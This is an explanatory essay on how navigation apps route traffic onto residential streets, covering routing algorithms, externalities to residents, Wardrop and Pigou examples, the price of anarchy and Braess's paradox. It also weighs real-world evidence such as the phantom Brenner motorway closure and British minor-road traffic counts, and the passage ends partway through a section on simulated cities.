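# What navigation apps that route traffic through neighborhoods teach about objectives for public AI systems

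## How a routing app chooses a route, and who is not counted

A navigation app recommends a route through a road network and changes the recommendation as traffic changes. Google owns two of the best known, Google Maps and Waze. People drive more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps alone, according to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020). Drivers have always taken shortcuts through side streets, but an app can suggest the same shortcut to everyone in a traffic jam at once, and people who live on those streets have objected. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news stories about such problems from 2010 to 2023, most of them British or American. The dispute raises a larger question of whose interests a system should count when its decisions affect a whole population but only some of those people asked for its help.

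Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road about one and a half lanes wide, close to Interstate 84. It typically carried 125 to 150 vehicles a day. *You Can Get There From Here*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that apps sent about 600 drivers down it when a crash slowed the interstate. In such a case, an app might calculate that a local street will save one driver three minutes, and give hundreds of other drivers the same advice.

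It is unclear how many of the 600 would have left the interstate without an app. The same question came up in Los Angeles in 2016, when residents of a canyon street in Sherman Oaks blamed Waze for a line of thirty cars at 7 a.m. WGBH reported that the city's transportation department would not name any one cause. It is easier to establish how the app chooses the routes it recommends.

### From the road map to the recommendation

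A routing app represents the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links called edges. Usually each point is a junction and each edge is a stretch of road. The app gives every edge a number called a weight, usually the predicted travel time, and compares routes by adding up the weights of their edges.

Google combines live locations from phones navigating with Google Maps with records of past traffic on the same roads, Lau explains, so that it can forecast conditions on a road the driver will reach in, say, forty minutes. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the model Google deployed to time candidate routes. The model works with strings of about twenty road segments, which average 50 to 100 metres each. For each segment, it uses speeds from the previous 34 minutes, in two-minute slices, and averages for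 that time of the week over the past 17 weeks. It then forecasts the crossing time for a driver who arrives now, or 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes from now. In Sydney, it cut the number of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40 percent.

Waze's method is similar but keeps a separate time for each way out of a segment, according to Waze's *Routing server*, so a left turn can be counted as slower than a right turn from the same road. Google tells developers that the forecast relies more on past traffic data where few phones report. For a quiet lane, that data comes from quiet mornings, so the first estimate of how well the lane will handle diverted traffic is likely to be too optimistic.

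Once every edge has a weight, finding the route with the lowest total is a textbook problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, which dates from 1959, starts at the origin and records the lowest total found so far for each junction. It repeatedly extends the search from the unexplored junction with the lowest total, and updates a neighbour's total whenever it finds a lower one. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing traffic complicates this. The method depends on the first part of a best route being a best route itself. Suppose a road takes ten minutes for a driver who enters it at minute 1, but one minute for a driver who enters at minute 2. The fastest trip then uses the slower way of reaching that road, and the algorithm misses it. The algorithm is reliable if nobody can leave a road sooner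 by entering it later, which is a reasonable assumption about most traffic.

The driver sees a short ranked list of routes. Waze publishes its ranking factors in order of importance: restrictions on a road or area, the user's preferences, the type of road, the estimated time of arrival, and the route's length and number of segments. Other companies disclose less. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) report in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* that Bing Maps gives travel time as its criterion and Mapbox gives the lowest probability of slowdowns. They found no description for Google Maps, and they had to assume that each service optimises each request separately. Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) give a similar account in *The power of collaboration*, writing that the leading products all route vehicles individually and that system-wide routing does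 not yet exist. Switching apps doesn't change much either, since the routes that Cornacchia and colleagues collected from different services overlapped by 76 percent on average.

### Four roads and one changed number

A driver at point A on a highway wants to reach D. The highway runs through B. A county road leads from A to C, and a local street runs from C to D. The figures are invented and are in minutes.

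| Road | Ordinary morning | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, A to B | 4 | 4 |
| Highway, B to D | 5 | 11 |
| County road, A to C | 5 | 5 |
| Local street, C to D | 7 | 7 |
| **Total by highway** | **9** | **15** |
| **Total by local street** | **12** | **12** |

On the ordinary morning, the search gives B a total of 4 minutes and C a total of 5. It extends the route from B first and reaches D at 9 minutes. Going through C would take 12, so the search keeps 9 as D's total. After the crash, the same steps give D a total of 15 minutes through B, then replace it with 12 when the search finds the route through C. The app now recommends going through C, which saves the driver three minutes.

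The local street took seven minutes to drive both before and after the crash. It became the best route because the crash made another road slower. Every driver who asks for the same trip at that moment gets the same route, because the app is working from the same inputs.

Some drivers follow the advice, and their phones report new speeds from the local street. If the street fills until it takes eleven minutes, the total for that route rises to 16 and the app recommends the highway again, so traffic may settle into a balance between the two. But this feedback corrects only for delay to drivers. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart-cities research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM how Berkeley put giant flowerpots in its intersections. Cars slowed down, the apps received the lower speeds, and the streets became less attractive as bypasses. The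 data doesn't include the noise residents hear in their bedrooms, and the app treats a street that carries heavy traffic smoothly past a school the same as an empty one.

### The people missing from the sum

A system's objective is the quantity its builders set it to maximize or minimize. In the example, it is the travel time of one trip. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, and it is a rough one even for drivers. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, found that the fastest route exactly matched the driver's actual route on only 39 percent of trips worldwide. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43 percent. The researchers then used about 110 million recorded trips to infer the penalties that would best explain the drivers' choices. This method,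 called inverse reinforcement learning, reached 50 percent.

So a company can fix a proxy that serves its users badly, but the fix does little for anyone else. Every recorded trip came from someone navigating with the app. The researchers list predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of name as road properties, but not residents or schools. A better model of drivers' preferences helps the people on a street only where drivers happen to share their wishes, for instance by disliking narrow roads.

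A user asks the system for a service, while a non-user is affected by its decisions without having asked for anything. The residents of the local street, the pedestrians who cross it and the pupils at its school are all non-users that morning, even if some of them use the same app at noon. The effects on them are externalities, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines as costs or benefits that result from one person's decision and fall on another who had no say in it. In the news stories that Schade and colleagues read, the costs ranged from blocked driveways to polluted air and accidents.

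The same search could take these people into account. Suppose the app adds four minutes to the local street's routing cost to represent the disturbance from one more car. The local route now totals 16 minutes against the highway's 15, so the search keeps the driver on the highway. Waze already adds penalty time for other purposes. According to Wazeopedia, the handbook for its volunteer map editors, Waze's server adds anything from seconds to hours to routes with undesirable features, without changing the arrival time on the screen. Arora and Kreidieh report that Google, in an experiment to relieve congestion in ten American cities, changed the routing costs of roughly a hundred road segments per city, and trips moved elsewhere.

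Unlike a penalty, a constraint is a limit the system may not cross, however much its objective would gain. With the four-minute penalty, the app still uses the street once the second stretch of highway takes more than twelve minutes. If the street is closed, the app cannot use it even when the highway takes two hours. Google's researchers represent a forbidden turn as a reward of minus infinity. Towns can already supply constraints, since Google takes data on restricted roads from local governments. Restrictions also come first among Waze's five ranking factors, none of which is a penalty that a town could set.

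On the bad morning, the search returned the fastest trip, as its designers intended. A more exact search would only have sent drivers down the lane more reliably. The fault was in the objective, which gave no weight to the lane's residents. Some of the problems on Hall Lane were of a different kind. At least three heavy vehicles bottomed out there and had to be towed. Waze designed its app for private cars, motorcycles and taxis, so a trucker who follows it gets a route meant for a car, and the app fails its own user. The diverted cars that got through and saved time are more instructive, because the app worked as intended for their drivers.

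Macfarlane doubts that the remedy is simple. She says routing programs run while people drive and "can't do a whole lot of thinking". Her colleague Ismaeel Babur would want an app to distinguish drivers who live or work on a street from those passing through, and he considers routing by purpose a much harder problem. They are right about penalties that depend on who is driving or how many other drivers the app is sending the same way. But a fixed penalty on a street adds almost no computation, as Waze's own penalties show. Better computation also wouldn't determine who should choose the four minutes, or on what evidence.

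Good intentions would not close the gap by themselves. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, imagine a provider that sincerely wants to do good as well as make money. Let *B* be the system's true benefit to everyone it touches, and *B̂* the version that the provider writes into its specification. Balancing *B̂* against its own gain, the provider settles on parameters *θ\**. Had it used *B*, it would have settled on *θ°*. The externality is the difference in true benefit:

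Δ*B* = *B*(*θ\**) − *B*(*θ°*)

When the difference is negative, people are worse off than they had to be. A provider that adds up benefits only for its users can treat every user fairly and still harm the residents of a street, because *B̂* leaves out the residents' losses.

Such a provider would also need to hear from the people it left out. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) pointed out that Waze had no explicit way to get feedback from non-users affected by its routing. *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, 2026) reports that the man, who lives near Detroit, was still complaining in November 2026 that he could not get it to stop. The cause may be a map error rather than a failure to count harm to residents, but either way he had information that the routing data lacked.

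### Dispatch, signals and the scale of a city

Ride-hailing dispatch and adaptive traffic signals raise the same problem. Companies such as Uber and Lyft use dispatch systems to assign cars to passengers and position idle cars. An idle car nearby shortens the next passenger's wait but takes up road space that other people need. Adaptive signals continually adjust their timing to the traffic that sensors detect. Extra green time for a queue of cars can make a pedestrian wait longer, and the sensors may not detect that pedestrian.

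Routing, dispatch and adaptive signal systems are all city-scale optimizers, systems whose many small decisions together shape conditions across a city. The rule that produces millions of routes or green lights matters even though each one hardly does. The term covers both public and private systems, and in practice ownership is mixed. Google, a private company, also uses AI to time city traffic lights through Project Green Light.

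Bellenguez and colleagues go further and argue that navigation platforms take over part of what local government does. An elected council decides what a street is for and answers to its residents, while an app that redirects traffic changes how the street is used through a technical choice no resident voted on. This may not give the company a council's duties, since its users are driving legally on public roads that the council can still close. But the effects on residents, such as the exhaust they breathe, are the same whether a public agency or a private firm wrote the app's objective.

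## Why the fastest route for each driver is not the best for the city

A routing app looks for the fastest route for one driver at a time. Even if every driver in a city followed perfect advice, their total driving time would usually be longer than necessary, because each car that joins a busy road delays the others, and its driver's own travel time doesn't include that delay. Economists and traffic engineers worked this out long before routing apps existed. Their examples are simple enough to work through by hand and can be extended to include effects on the people who live along the route.

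### Wardrop's two principles

In 1952 the British traffic researcher Wardrop asked, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, how traffic would divide among several routes between the same two places. He proposed two criteria. The first is that every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. This is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. The second is that the average journey time is as low as possible. This is the system optimum, which for a fixed number of trips gives the lowest total travel time for all drivers.

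Wardrop thought the first criterion was quite likely in practice, since drivers would keep switching routes until nobody could gain by it. He considered the second more efficient because it minimizes the total time that all vehicles spend travelling. Both criteria are based only on travel time, so they leave out the effects of traffic on people who live beside the road.

In Wardrop's example of three hypothetical routes, the second criterion reduced average travel times only slightly. The reduction is much larger in a simpler example.

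### A highway and a local street

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou imagined two parallel roads, as *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) recounts. Suppose one is a highway that takes an hour regardless of traffic, and the other is a local street that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it. If 30 percent of drivers use the street, it takes 18 minutes.

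The street is faster as long as anyone is still on the highway, so drivers keep switching until everyone is on the street (*x* = 1). The trip then takes everyone an hour, the same as if the street did not exist.

The total time, counting all the drivers together as one unit, is

*T*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) + *x*²

The first term is the time spent on the highway and the second is the time on the street. The total is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where its slope, −1 + 2*x*, is zero. The total is then 3/4, compared with 1 when each driver chooses alone. Half the drivers still take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off. But this split won't last by itself, because any driver on the highway can save almost half an hour by moving to the street.

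A toll can keep traffic at the optimum. The total time spent on the street is *x*², which grows at a rate of 2*x* as drivers join. Of that, *x* is the joining driver's own travel time, and the other *x* is the delay added for drivers already there. The toll has to equal this added delay. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) gives the general formula, in which the toll on any road equals the flow of traffic multiplied by the rate at which delay rises with flow. Economists call this a marginal-cost toll. At the optimum the street's flow is 1/2 and its delay rises at a rate of 1, so the toll should be worth half an hour of a driver's time. If drivers value an hour at $20, that is $10. Counting the toll as time, the street takes *x* + 1/2 hours and the highway takes 1, so the two are equal when *x* = 1/2.

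Drivers gain nothing from the toll unless they get the money back. Those on the street save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour, and those on the highway still take an hour, so the whole saving becomes toll revenue. Youn and colleagues raise the same problem for the delay formulas that engineers commonly use. An app could produce the same split between the two roads without a toll by adding half an hour to the street's travel time when it chooses routes, much as Google adjusted its route calculations in its ten-city experiment. But a driver who ignored the app could then arrive sooner than one who followed it.

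### Adding the residents

Suppose now that each unit of traffic on the local street does harm *h* to the people who live there, measured in hours of driving time so that it can go into the same sum. The total becomes

*T*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) + *x*² + *hx*

The total has slope −1 + 2*x* + *h*, so it is lowest at *x* = (1 − *h*)/2. If *h* = 0.5, the best share is 1/4.

| Share of drivers on the street | Drivers' time | Harm to residents | Total |
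|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each driver takes the fastest route) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 (lowest total driving time) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 1/4 (lowest total including residents) | 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Coordinating the drivers achieves most of the improvement here and halves the traffic on the street as a side effect. But the street still carries twice as many cars as it should. Reducing its share of the traffic from 1/2 to 1/4 adds 0.0625 hours to the drivers' travel time and spares the residents 0.125. Because the drivers would lose time, they would never make this change on their own, however well they coordinated.

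Coordination also helps the residents in this example, because the road that clogs up is theirs. Suppose instead that the highway slows as it fills and the local street always takes an hour. If drivers choose for themselves, they all stay on the highway and the street is quiet. The system optimum moves half of them onto the street. Driving time falls from 1 to 0.75, but the harm to residents rises from 0 to 0.25, so the total doesn't change. With any *h* above 0.5, coordination would make the total worse. So network-aware routing, which accounts for how each trip affects other traffic, could send more cars past people's houses than selfish routing does if it minimizes only driving time.

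In the original example, a toll can still produce the best result if it also counts the harm to residents. It has to cover the delay to other drivers, now 1/4 of an hour, plus the harm of 1/2, so it rises to 3/4 of an hour. If *h* is 1 or more, the best share is zero and the town may as well close the street to through traffic. These results depend on estimating *h*, which means converting noise, fumes and danger into hours of driving. The formula also assumes that the first car of the morning does as much harm as the thousandth, which is doubtful on a quiet lane.

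### How much time selfish routing can waste

Researchers measure the inefficiency of selfish routing with the price of anarchy, which is total travel time in the user equilibrium divided by total travel time in the system optimum. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it can never exceed 4/3 if delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) stress in *When is selfish routing bad?* that this limit holds for a network of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations.

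The proof is short. Let *f* be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and *f\** its traffic in the optimum, and let the road take *c*(*f*) = *af* + *b*. First, hold every road's travel time at its equilibrium level. Every driver is already on a fastest route, so moving them all to the optimal pattern would save nothing at those fixed times:

*C*(equilibrium) ≤ sum over roads of *f\** · *c*(*f*)

In reality the times change when the drivers move. On each road, this lowers the right-hand side by at most *af\**(*f* − *f\**). The numbers *f\** and *f* − *f\** add up to *f*, so their product is at most *f*²/4, and the reduction is at most a quarter of the time that drivers spent on that road in equilibrium. Therefore

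*C*(equilibrium) ≤ *C*(optimum) + ¼ *C*(equilibrium)

which rearranges to the bound of 4/3. The same argument works if some drivers know fewer roads than others, as Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016). They also point out that the bound applies to the total and not to each group. In Pigou's example, drivers who know only the local street take an hour in equilibrium and half an hour in the optimum, so selfish routing doubles their time.

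Delays on a real road usually stay small until traffic reaches a certain level, then rise sharply. If Pigou's street takes *x*⁴ hours instead of *x*, selfish drivers still all end up on it and take an hour. But the optimum now puts about 67 percent of them on the street, where they take only 12 minutes, and the average over all drivers falls to 0.465 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.465, or about 2.15. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, give the same figure as the bound for fourth-power delays, which they describe as a reasonable model of road traffic. The ratio can grow without limit as delays get steeper.

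Once the totals include harm to residents, the ratio of the selfish total to the best total has no limit with linear delays either. With *h* = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 to 0.9375, or 1.6, which is already above 4/3. When *h* is 1 or more, the best total is 1 and the selfish total is 1 + *h*, so the ratio grows with the harm. The theorem works because drivers respond to the part of the delay they create that slows them down too, but they don't respond at all to the harm to residents.

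### When another road makes everyone slower

In Pigou's example the street does drivers no harm, but the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives his original numbers, which are easiest to read as minutes.

Six cars travel from the same start to the same destination by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Three cars take each route, so every car's trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

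Now the city builds a link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. Driving the link takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. A driver on the first route tries it and takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, saving two minutes. But this puts a fourth car on the second narrow road, so the three drivers on the second route now take 93 minutes. One of them switches to the link as well, which cuts that driver's time to 92 minutes. The first narrow road now also has four cars, and all six drivers take 92 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, but all six would save nine minutes if nobody used the link.

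Better information did not get drivers out of this trap in a simulation by Bittihn and Schadschneider, which moved individual cars along the roads with some randomness. Drivers relied on their memory of past trips in one version and on predictions similar to those of a navigation app in another. Both kinds of information led them to the user equilibrium, even when the extra road had made that equilibrium slower. This is what one would expect, since each driver in Braess's example already correctly picks the fastest route available.

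Youn and colleagues looked for such roads on real maps. They modelled trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common on a network of 246 street segments, removing one segment at a time. Most removals slowed traffic, but removing any one of six segments sped it up. They found seven such segments in London and twelve in New York. The segments differ depending on where trips start and end, so the results can't be used as lists of streets to close. Still, they suggest that closing a street to protect a town's residents does not always slow drivers down.

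An app can have a similar effect without anyone building a road, because showing drivers a road they didn't know about gives them a new route. In what Acemoglu and colleagues call the informational Braess paradox, some drivers learn about more roads and their own trips become slower as a result.

In one of the paper's examples, drivers can take a direct road or go through a midpoint in two stages, with a choice of two roads at each stage. A large group of 3.25 units of traffic knows the direct road and one road for each stage. A small group of 1 unit knows the direct road and the other road for each stage. Every trip takes 2.5 units of time. The large group then learns about the small group's first-stage road, which is quicker than its own. More of the large group now goes through the midpoint, and the newly shared road fills up, so the small group moves to the direct road. Traffic there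 rises from 2.5 units to 2.75, and the travel time rises by the same amount. The large group's new route also ends up taking 2.75. Every trip now takes 10 percent longer, even for the drivers who got the information.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this paradox cannot occur in networks made of sections joined end to end, where within each section every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Few real networks look like that. For all other networks, their theorem shows only that some set of delays would produce the paradox. They leave open how often real delays do so, whether anyone can detect the paradox in a real city, and how much the extra information harms other drivers. They mention that residents may suffer more noise on side streets, but their model does not include noise.

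### What happens as more drivers use an app

Before navigation apps, drivers were unlikely to be in a user equilibrium, since most of them didn't know how fast traffic was moving on other roads. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) models how apps changed this on Interstate 210 near Pasadena, outside Los Angeles, and two parallel main roads, one to the north and one to the south, with 27,500 vehicles an hour. When nobody has an app, which the paper takes to represent conditions around 2005, most drivers stay on the freeway, even though it is slow and the other two roads are fast. As the share of app users grows, more cars leave the freeway and the travel times on the three roads converge, becoming equal when about 17 percent of drivers use an app.

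On this account, once a small minority of drivers use the app, the alternative roads are no longer faster, and further app users have no reason to leave the freeway. But the 17 percent comes from a simulation of one corridor at one level of traffic, and it depends on how many drivers without an app would have taken a detour anyway. Local commuters knew about these roads before 2005. The two alternatives are also main roads with traffic lights, not residential streets, though Keimer and colleagues note that they handle diverted traffic less efficiently than a freeway does.

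In such models, route recommendations can lead to worse outcomes than equal travel times across routes. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, observe that earlier models let any number of cars enter a road at once, and they add a limit for each road. Their model has two routes that together have room for all the traffic. If many drivers use an app and follow it closely, it can send more cars towards one route than can enter it. The excess cars wait at the entrance in a queue that keeps growing, even though a different split would have let everyone through. They found the same effect in a commercial traffic simulator.

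Drivers without an app may respond in ways that make congestion worse. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models a mix of drivers, in which app users share their travel times with each other while the rest learn from experience. The two groups can end up on different routes, which leaves some street capacity poorly used and increases congestion overall.

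### How real traffic compares

Most of these models assume that the number of trips is fixed and that every driver wants only to save time. Neither assumption is quite true. Wardrop already noted that drivers also care about road conditions and comfort, and Google's trip records show that they often choose slower routes. If coordination made driving faster, it might attract more drivers, as new roads tend to do, which would cancel some of the time saved.

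Some of the best direct evidence comes from Singapore, where thousands of students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds. Monnot and colleagues compared the students' morning trips to school with the best times from Google's directions service. Across all students, the recorded trips took 1.11 to 1.22 times as long as the best ones. The ratio was about 1 for public transport. For cars, it was 1.40 against Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.94 against its times for light traffic.

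The car figures measure something different from the 4/3 bound. Google's best time is the fastest trip for one traveller, whereas the system optimum is a pattern for everybody at once. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a later version of the study, dropped the claim to have measured the price of anarchy. It compared each trip with the time it would take if the traveller had the network to themselves, and reported a ratio of 1.34. Part of that gap is due to the number of vehicles and would remain under any routing, so the figure is best read as a ceiling on what coordination could save.

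The researchers also used the same data to test Wardrop's first criterion, which requires equal travel times on all routes in use. They grouped students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means. Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Yet 94 percent of the students who always travelled by the same means kept to the same route from day to day. People seem to settle for routes that are good enough, and an app could move them closer to Wardrop's equilibrium.

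Estimates for whole road networks rely on models and vary widely. Youn and colleagues found that selfish routing could add up to 30 percent to travel time in Boston, 28 percent in New York and 24 percent in London. Each figure is the peak for a single pair of places at the worst level of traffic, and assumes that delay rises with the tenth power of traffic. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues used delays that rise less steeply and 528 pairs of places in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and found a loss of only 0.5 percent at the median level of traffic. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from real speeds on 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts, recorded every minute of 2012. They calculated the price of anarchy by working out which delays and trips would make the observed traffic a user equilibrium. This method assumes that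 drivers had already reached an equilibrium, which the Singapore data give some reason to doubt.

A theoretical result helps explain the low figure for Sioux Falls. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that for a large class of delay functions, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. Drivers barely slow each other down when roads are empty, and there are no better routes to send them on when all the roads are full. Monnot and colleagues warn that a city can therefore have a price of anarchy of 1, the best possible value, while it is in gridlock.

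A price of anarchy close to 1 can also hide a large effect on residents. Suppose Pigou's two roads again, but with ten times as many drivers, so that the street takes an hour once a tenth of them are on it. In equilibrium, a tenth of the drivers use the street and everyone takes an hour, while in the system optimum only a twentieth use it. The price of anarchy is about 1.03, and perfect coordination would save drivers just 2.5 percent of their time, but it would halve traffic on the local street.

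## What is known about the effect of navigation apps on local streets

Modeling how drivers fill a local street until it is no faster than the highway is easier than finding out what has happened on real streets. A resident who blames an app for the traffic outside is claiming that traffic on the street has risen, that the app caused the rise, and that residents are worse off. Each claim needs different evidence. Cars are easy to count, but few people think to count them before the trouble begins. Showing that an app sent the cars requires knowing where the drivers would have gone without it. The harm that traffic does has its own research literature, most of which is not about apps.

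### Reports from residents and officials

The residents of Sherman Oaks in Los Angeles who blamed Waze in 2016 had good reason to think that traffic had increased on their street, which runs parallel to the 405 freeway. One had grown up there, and another told WGBH that he now moved his car out of the garage at 6 a.m. because he would struggle to back out of his driveway later. But residents can't see why each driver chose their street. WGBH also spoke to a Lyft driver who had used back roads to avoid the 405 for years and now turns to Waze when the old shortcuts are full.

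According to a 2016 Washington Post story reprinted in the NZ Herald, some residential streets in councilman Bates Mattison's district in Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta, had 45,000 more cars a day as commuters with apps headed for Interstate 85. That is hard to believe of any single street, since it would mean an extra car every two seconds, day and night. The figure may be a total for several streets, but the story gives no source or method for it. The story also attributes the problem to population growth, which had begun to overwhelm the main intersections. Mattison thought the apps had not created the traffic but had given drivers options they wouldn't have known about.

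In the same story, a Maryland man named Connor tried Waze and confirmed that it was sending drivers down his street, which most complaints only assume. His test couldn't show how many drivers took the advice. The traffic had arrived with roadworks nearby. It fell when the work ended, but by Connor's estimate it stayed at three or four times its level before the roadworks. If he was right, the roadworks cannot explain the remaining traffic. Some drivers had probably kept using a shortcut they had learned from an app or by following the car in front.

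In October 2024, the mayors of Vipiteno and Brenner, two Italian towns near the Austrian border, blamed Google Maps for weekend traffic jams. Marchese (2024), in *Paesi intasati al Brennero, sindaci contro Google*, reported 50,000 vehicle passages on the state road at Vipiteno in one weekend. This looks more like a proper count, but the article gives no figure from an earlier year for comparison. Roadworks and German tourists returning home had slowed the motorway, so many drivers had a reason to leave it with or without an app. Brenner's mayor, Martin Alber, gave a more telling example of drivers who followed their navigation systems to avoid a two-kilometre detour and ended up on a very narrow lane at Moncucco, which few tourists would have found by themselves.

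The Southfield homeowner's complaint of November 2026, reported by Kast and Oldani, comes from a single household and can't show how much traffic apps divert. Collecting more stories doesn't solve the problem. Schade and colleagues chose 90 newspaper stories in which navigation technology was blamed for an incident, and they dropped many about crowded side streets that didn't mention it. Their collection therefore can't show how much cut-through traffic (vehicles using local streets to cross an area where their trip neither starts nor ends) comes from apps. They also warn that frequent coverage of Leonia, New Jersey, where the state has counted traffic, may have biased the set. They relied on newspapers because there was no public documentation of such incidents, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which funded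 the work.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

An app's effect on a street is the number of cars there minus the number that would have come without the app. Nobody can observe the second number, and several things changed it while apps were spreading. Growing towns had more drivers, and roadworks pushed cars off main roads for months at a time. Drivers had always told each other about shortcuts, so some would have found them anyway. Apps also reached most towns within a few years of each other, which leaves few similar places without them for comparison.

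Google and Waze could help answer this question, since they know which routes they recommended and can see where users' phones went afterward. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, complained that remarkably little of this information is public. Even one company's full records would leave out drivers who don't use its app, as Cornacchia and colleagues point out. Those drivers are affected too, because when app users leave a jammed highway, traffic speeds up for everyone still on it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would miss that part of the effect.

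A company can also measure the effect of its routing by changing it deliberately. Google did this in an experiment in ten cities, and Google Research reported that driving speeds on the targeted road segments rose by about 2 percent. Google's recommendations evidently redirect enough cars to have a measurable effect on traffic.

### Motorways that closed only on the map

The best evidence that apps can send drivers off a motorway comes from a Google Maps error. On the morning of 30 May 2024, the app showed the Brenner motorway as closed between Vipiteno and the Austrian border, although it was open. Espansione TV's *Google Maps riapre dopo quasi un giorno l'A22 al Brennero* (2024) describes how the operator's control room noticed a sudden rush of cars at the normally quiet Vipiteno exit. The staff soon worked out that the app was directing drivers to leave there and continue on the state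 road. Blitz Quotidiano's *Google Maps cancella un tratto di Autobrennero* reports that hundreds of vehicles did so and paralysed the state road. The motorway company had to report the error through the app because it had no phone number to call, and Google Maps took almost a day to correct it.

Most of the usual alternative explanations don't fit this case. No crash had blocked the motorway, and people who already knew the state road had no special reason to choose it that morning. Trasporti-Italia's *Brennero falsa interruzione stradale, navigatori in tilt e caos in autostrada* (2024) does mention a holiday in Austria, a ban on lorries heading for the border from Vipiteno, and heavy traffic on more than 100 kilometres of the motorway further south, so some drivers may have left to escape a queue. But a busy holiday doesn't explain a sudden rush to one quiet exit just before a closure that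 existed only on the map.

Similar errors have happened since. 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway* reported one farther south on the same motorway, between Bolzano and Trento. In May 2025, Google Maps showed motorways across Germany as closed at the start of a holiday weekend. According to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025), Google Maps users jammed the smaller roads, while Apple Maps and Waze correctly showed the motorways as clear.

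These cases probably exaggerate the everyday influence of apps, because a driver who believes the road ahead is closed has to leave it, while one who could save three minutes may not bother. None of the reports includes a count of the cars on the local roads.

### Ten years of British traffic counts

Official figures show that traffic on Britain's minor roads rose from 108 billion vehicle miles in 2010 to 136 billion in 2019, or 26 percent, while traffic on major roads rose by 12 percent. Metz thinks digital navigation is the most likely main cause of the growth on minor roads, because it opened them to drivers without local knowledge. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Van traffic on urban minor roads grew by 49 percent, but vans still made up only 15 percent of the traffic there in 2019. Schemes to keep through traffic out of neighbourhoods should have reduced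 the total.

The 26 percent figure is uncertain. Britain has too many minor roads to count them all, so the Department for Transport counts traffic at a fixed sample every year and scales up the result. Once a decade it checks this against a much larger sample, most recently of 10,000 locations. The fixed sample had shown growth of only 6 percent. The estimate for 2019 from the larger sample was 19 percent higher, so more than three-quarters of the reported growth comes from the correction. In London, the correction turned a 1.8 percent fall in traffic on all roads between 2009 and 2018 into a 17.9 percent rise. This conflicted with Transport for London's own figures, which led the department to review its method.

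Metz takes the size of the correction as a sign of real change. He argues that if traffic had grown evenly on all minor roads, the fixed sample would have picked it up, so growth must have been uneven, as one would expect if apps divert cars around particular jams. But new housing could also make growth uneven, and a sample can become unrepresentative for many reasons. The department spread its correction over the whole decade, so the steady rise in the published series can't show whether traffic jumped when apps became popular.

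As a better test, Metz suggests comparing traffic growth on minor roads with congestion on the major roads next to them. If apps are responsible, traffic should have grown most on minor roads that let drivers avoid congestion.

Apps can also draw local traffic onto main roads. For a trip of about 16 miles from Barnet, in north London, to Ware, Google Maps recommended a detour on the M25 motorway that saved four minutes over the direct route on lesser roads. After a nearby stretch of the M25 gained a lane in each direction, traffic rose well above the forecast. Metz suspects that much of the increase came from local trips, but concedes that the traffic counts can't show how much apps contributed.

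### Simulated cities

In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, the pull towards main roads was the stronger effect. Cornacchia and colleagues based the trips on GPS records of private cars in the morning peak. They gave some of the drivers routes from a real navigation service, raising the share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and ran each step ten times with different drivers. The other drivers chose their own routes with imperfect knowledge, which the simulator represented by multiplying each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5 and finding the fastest route from the distorted times.

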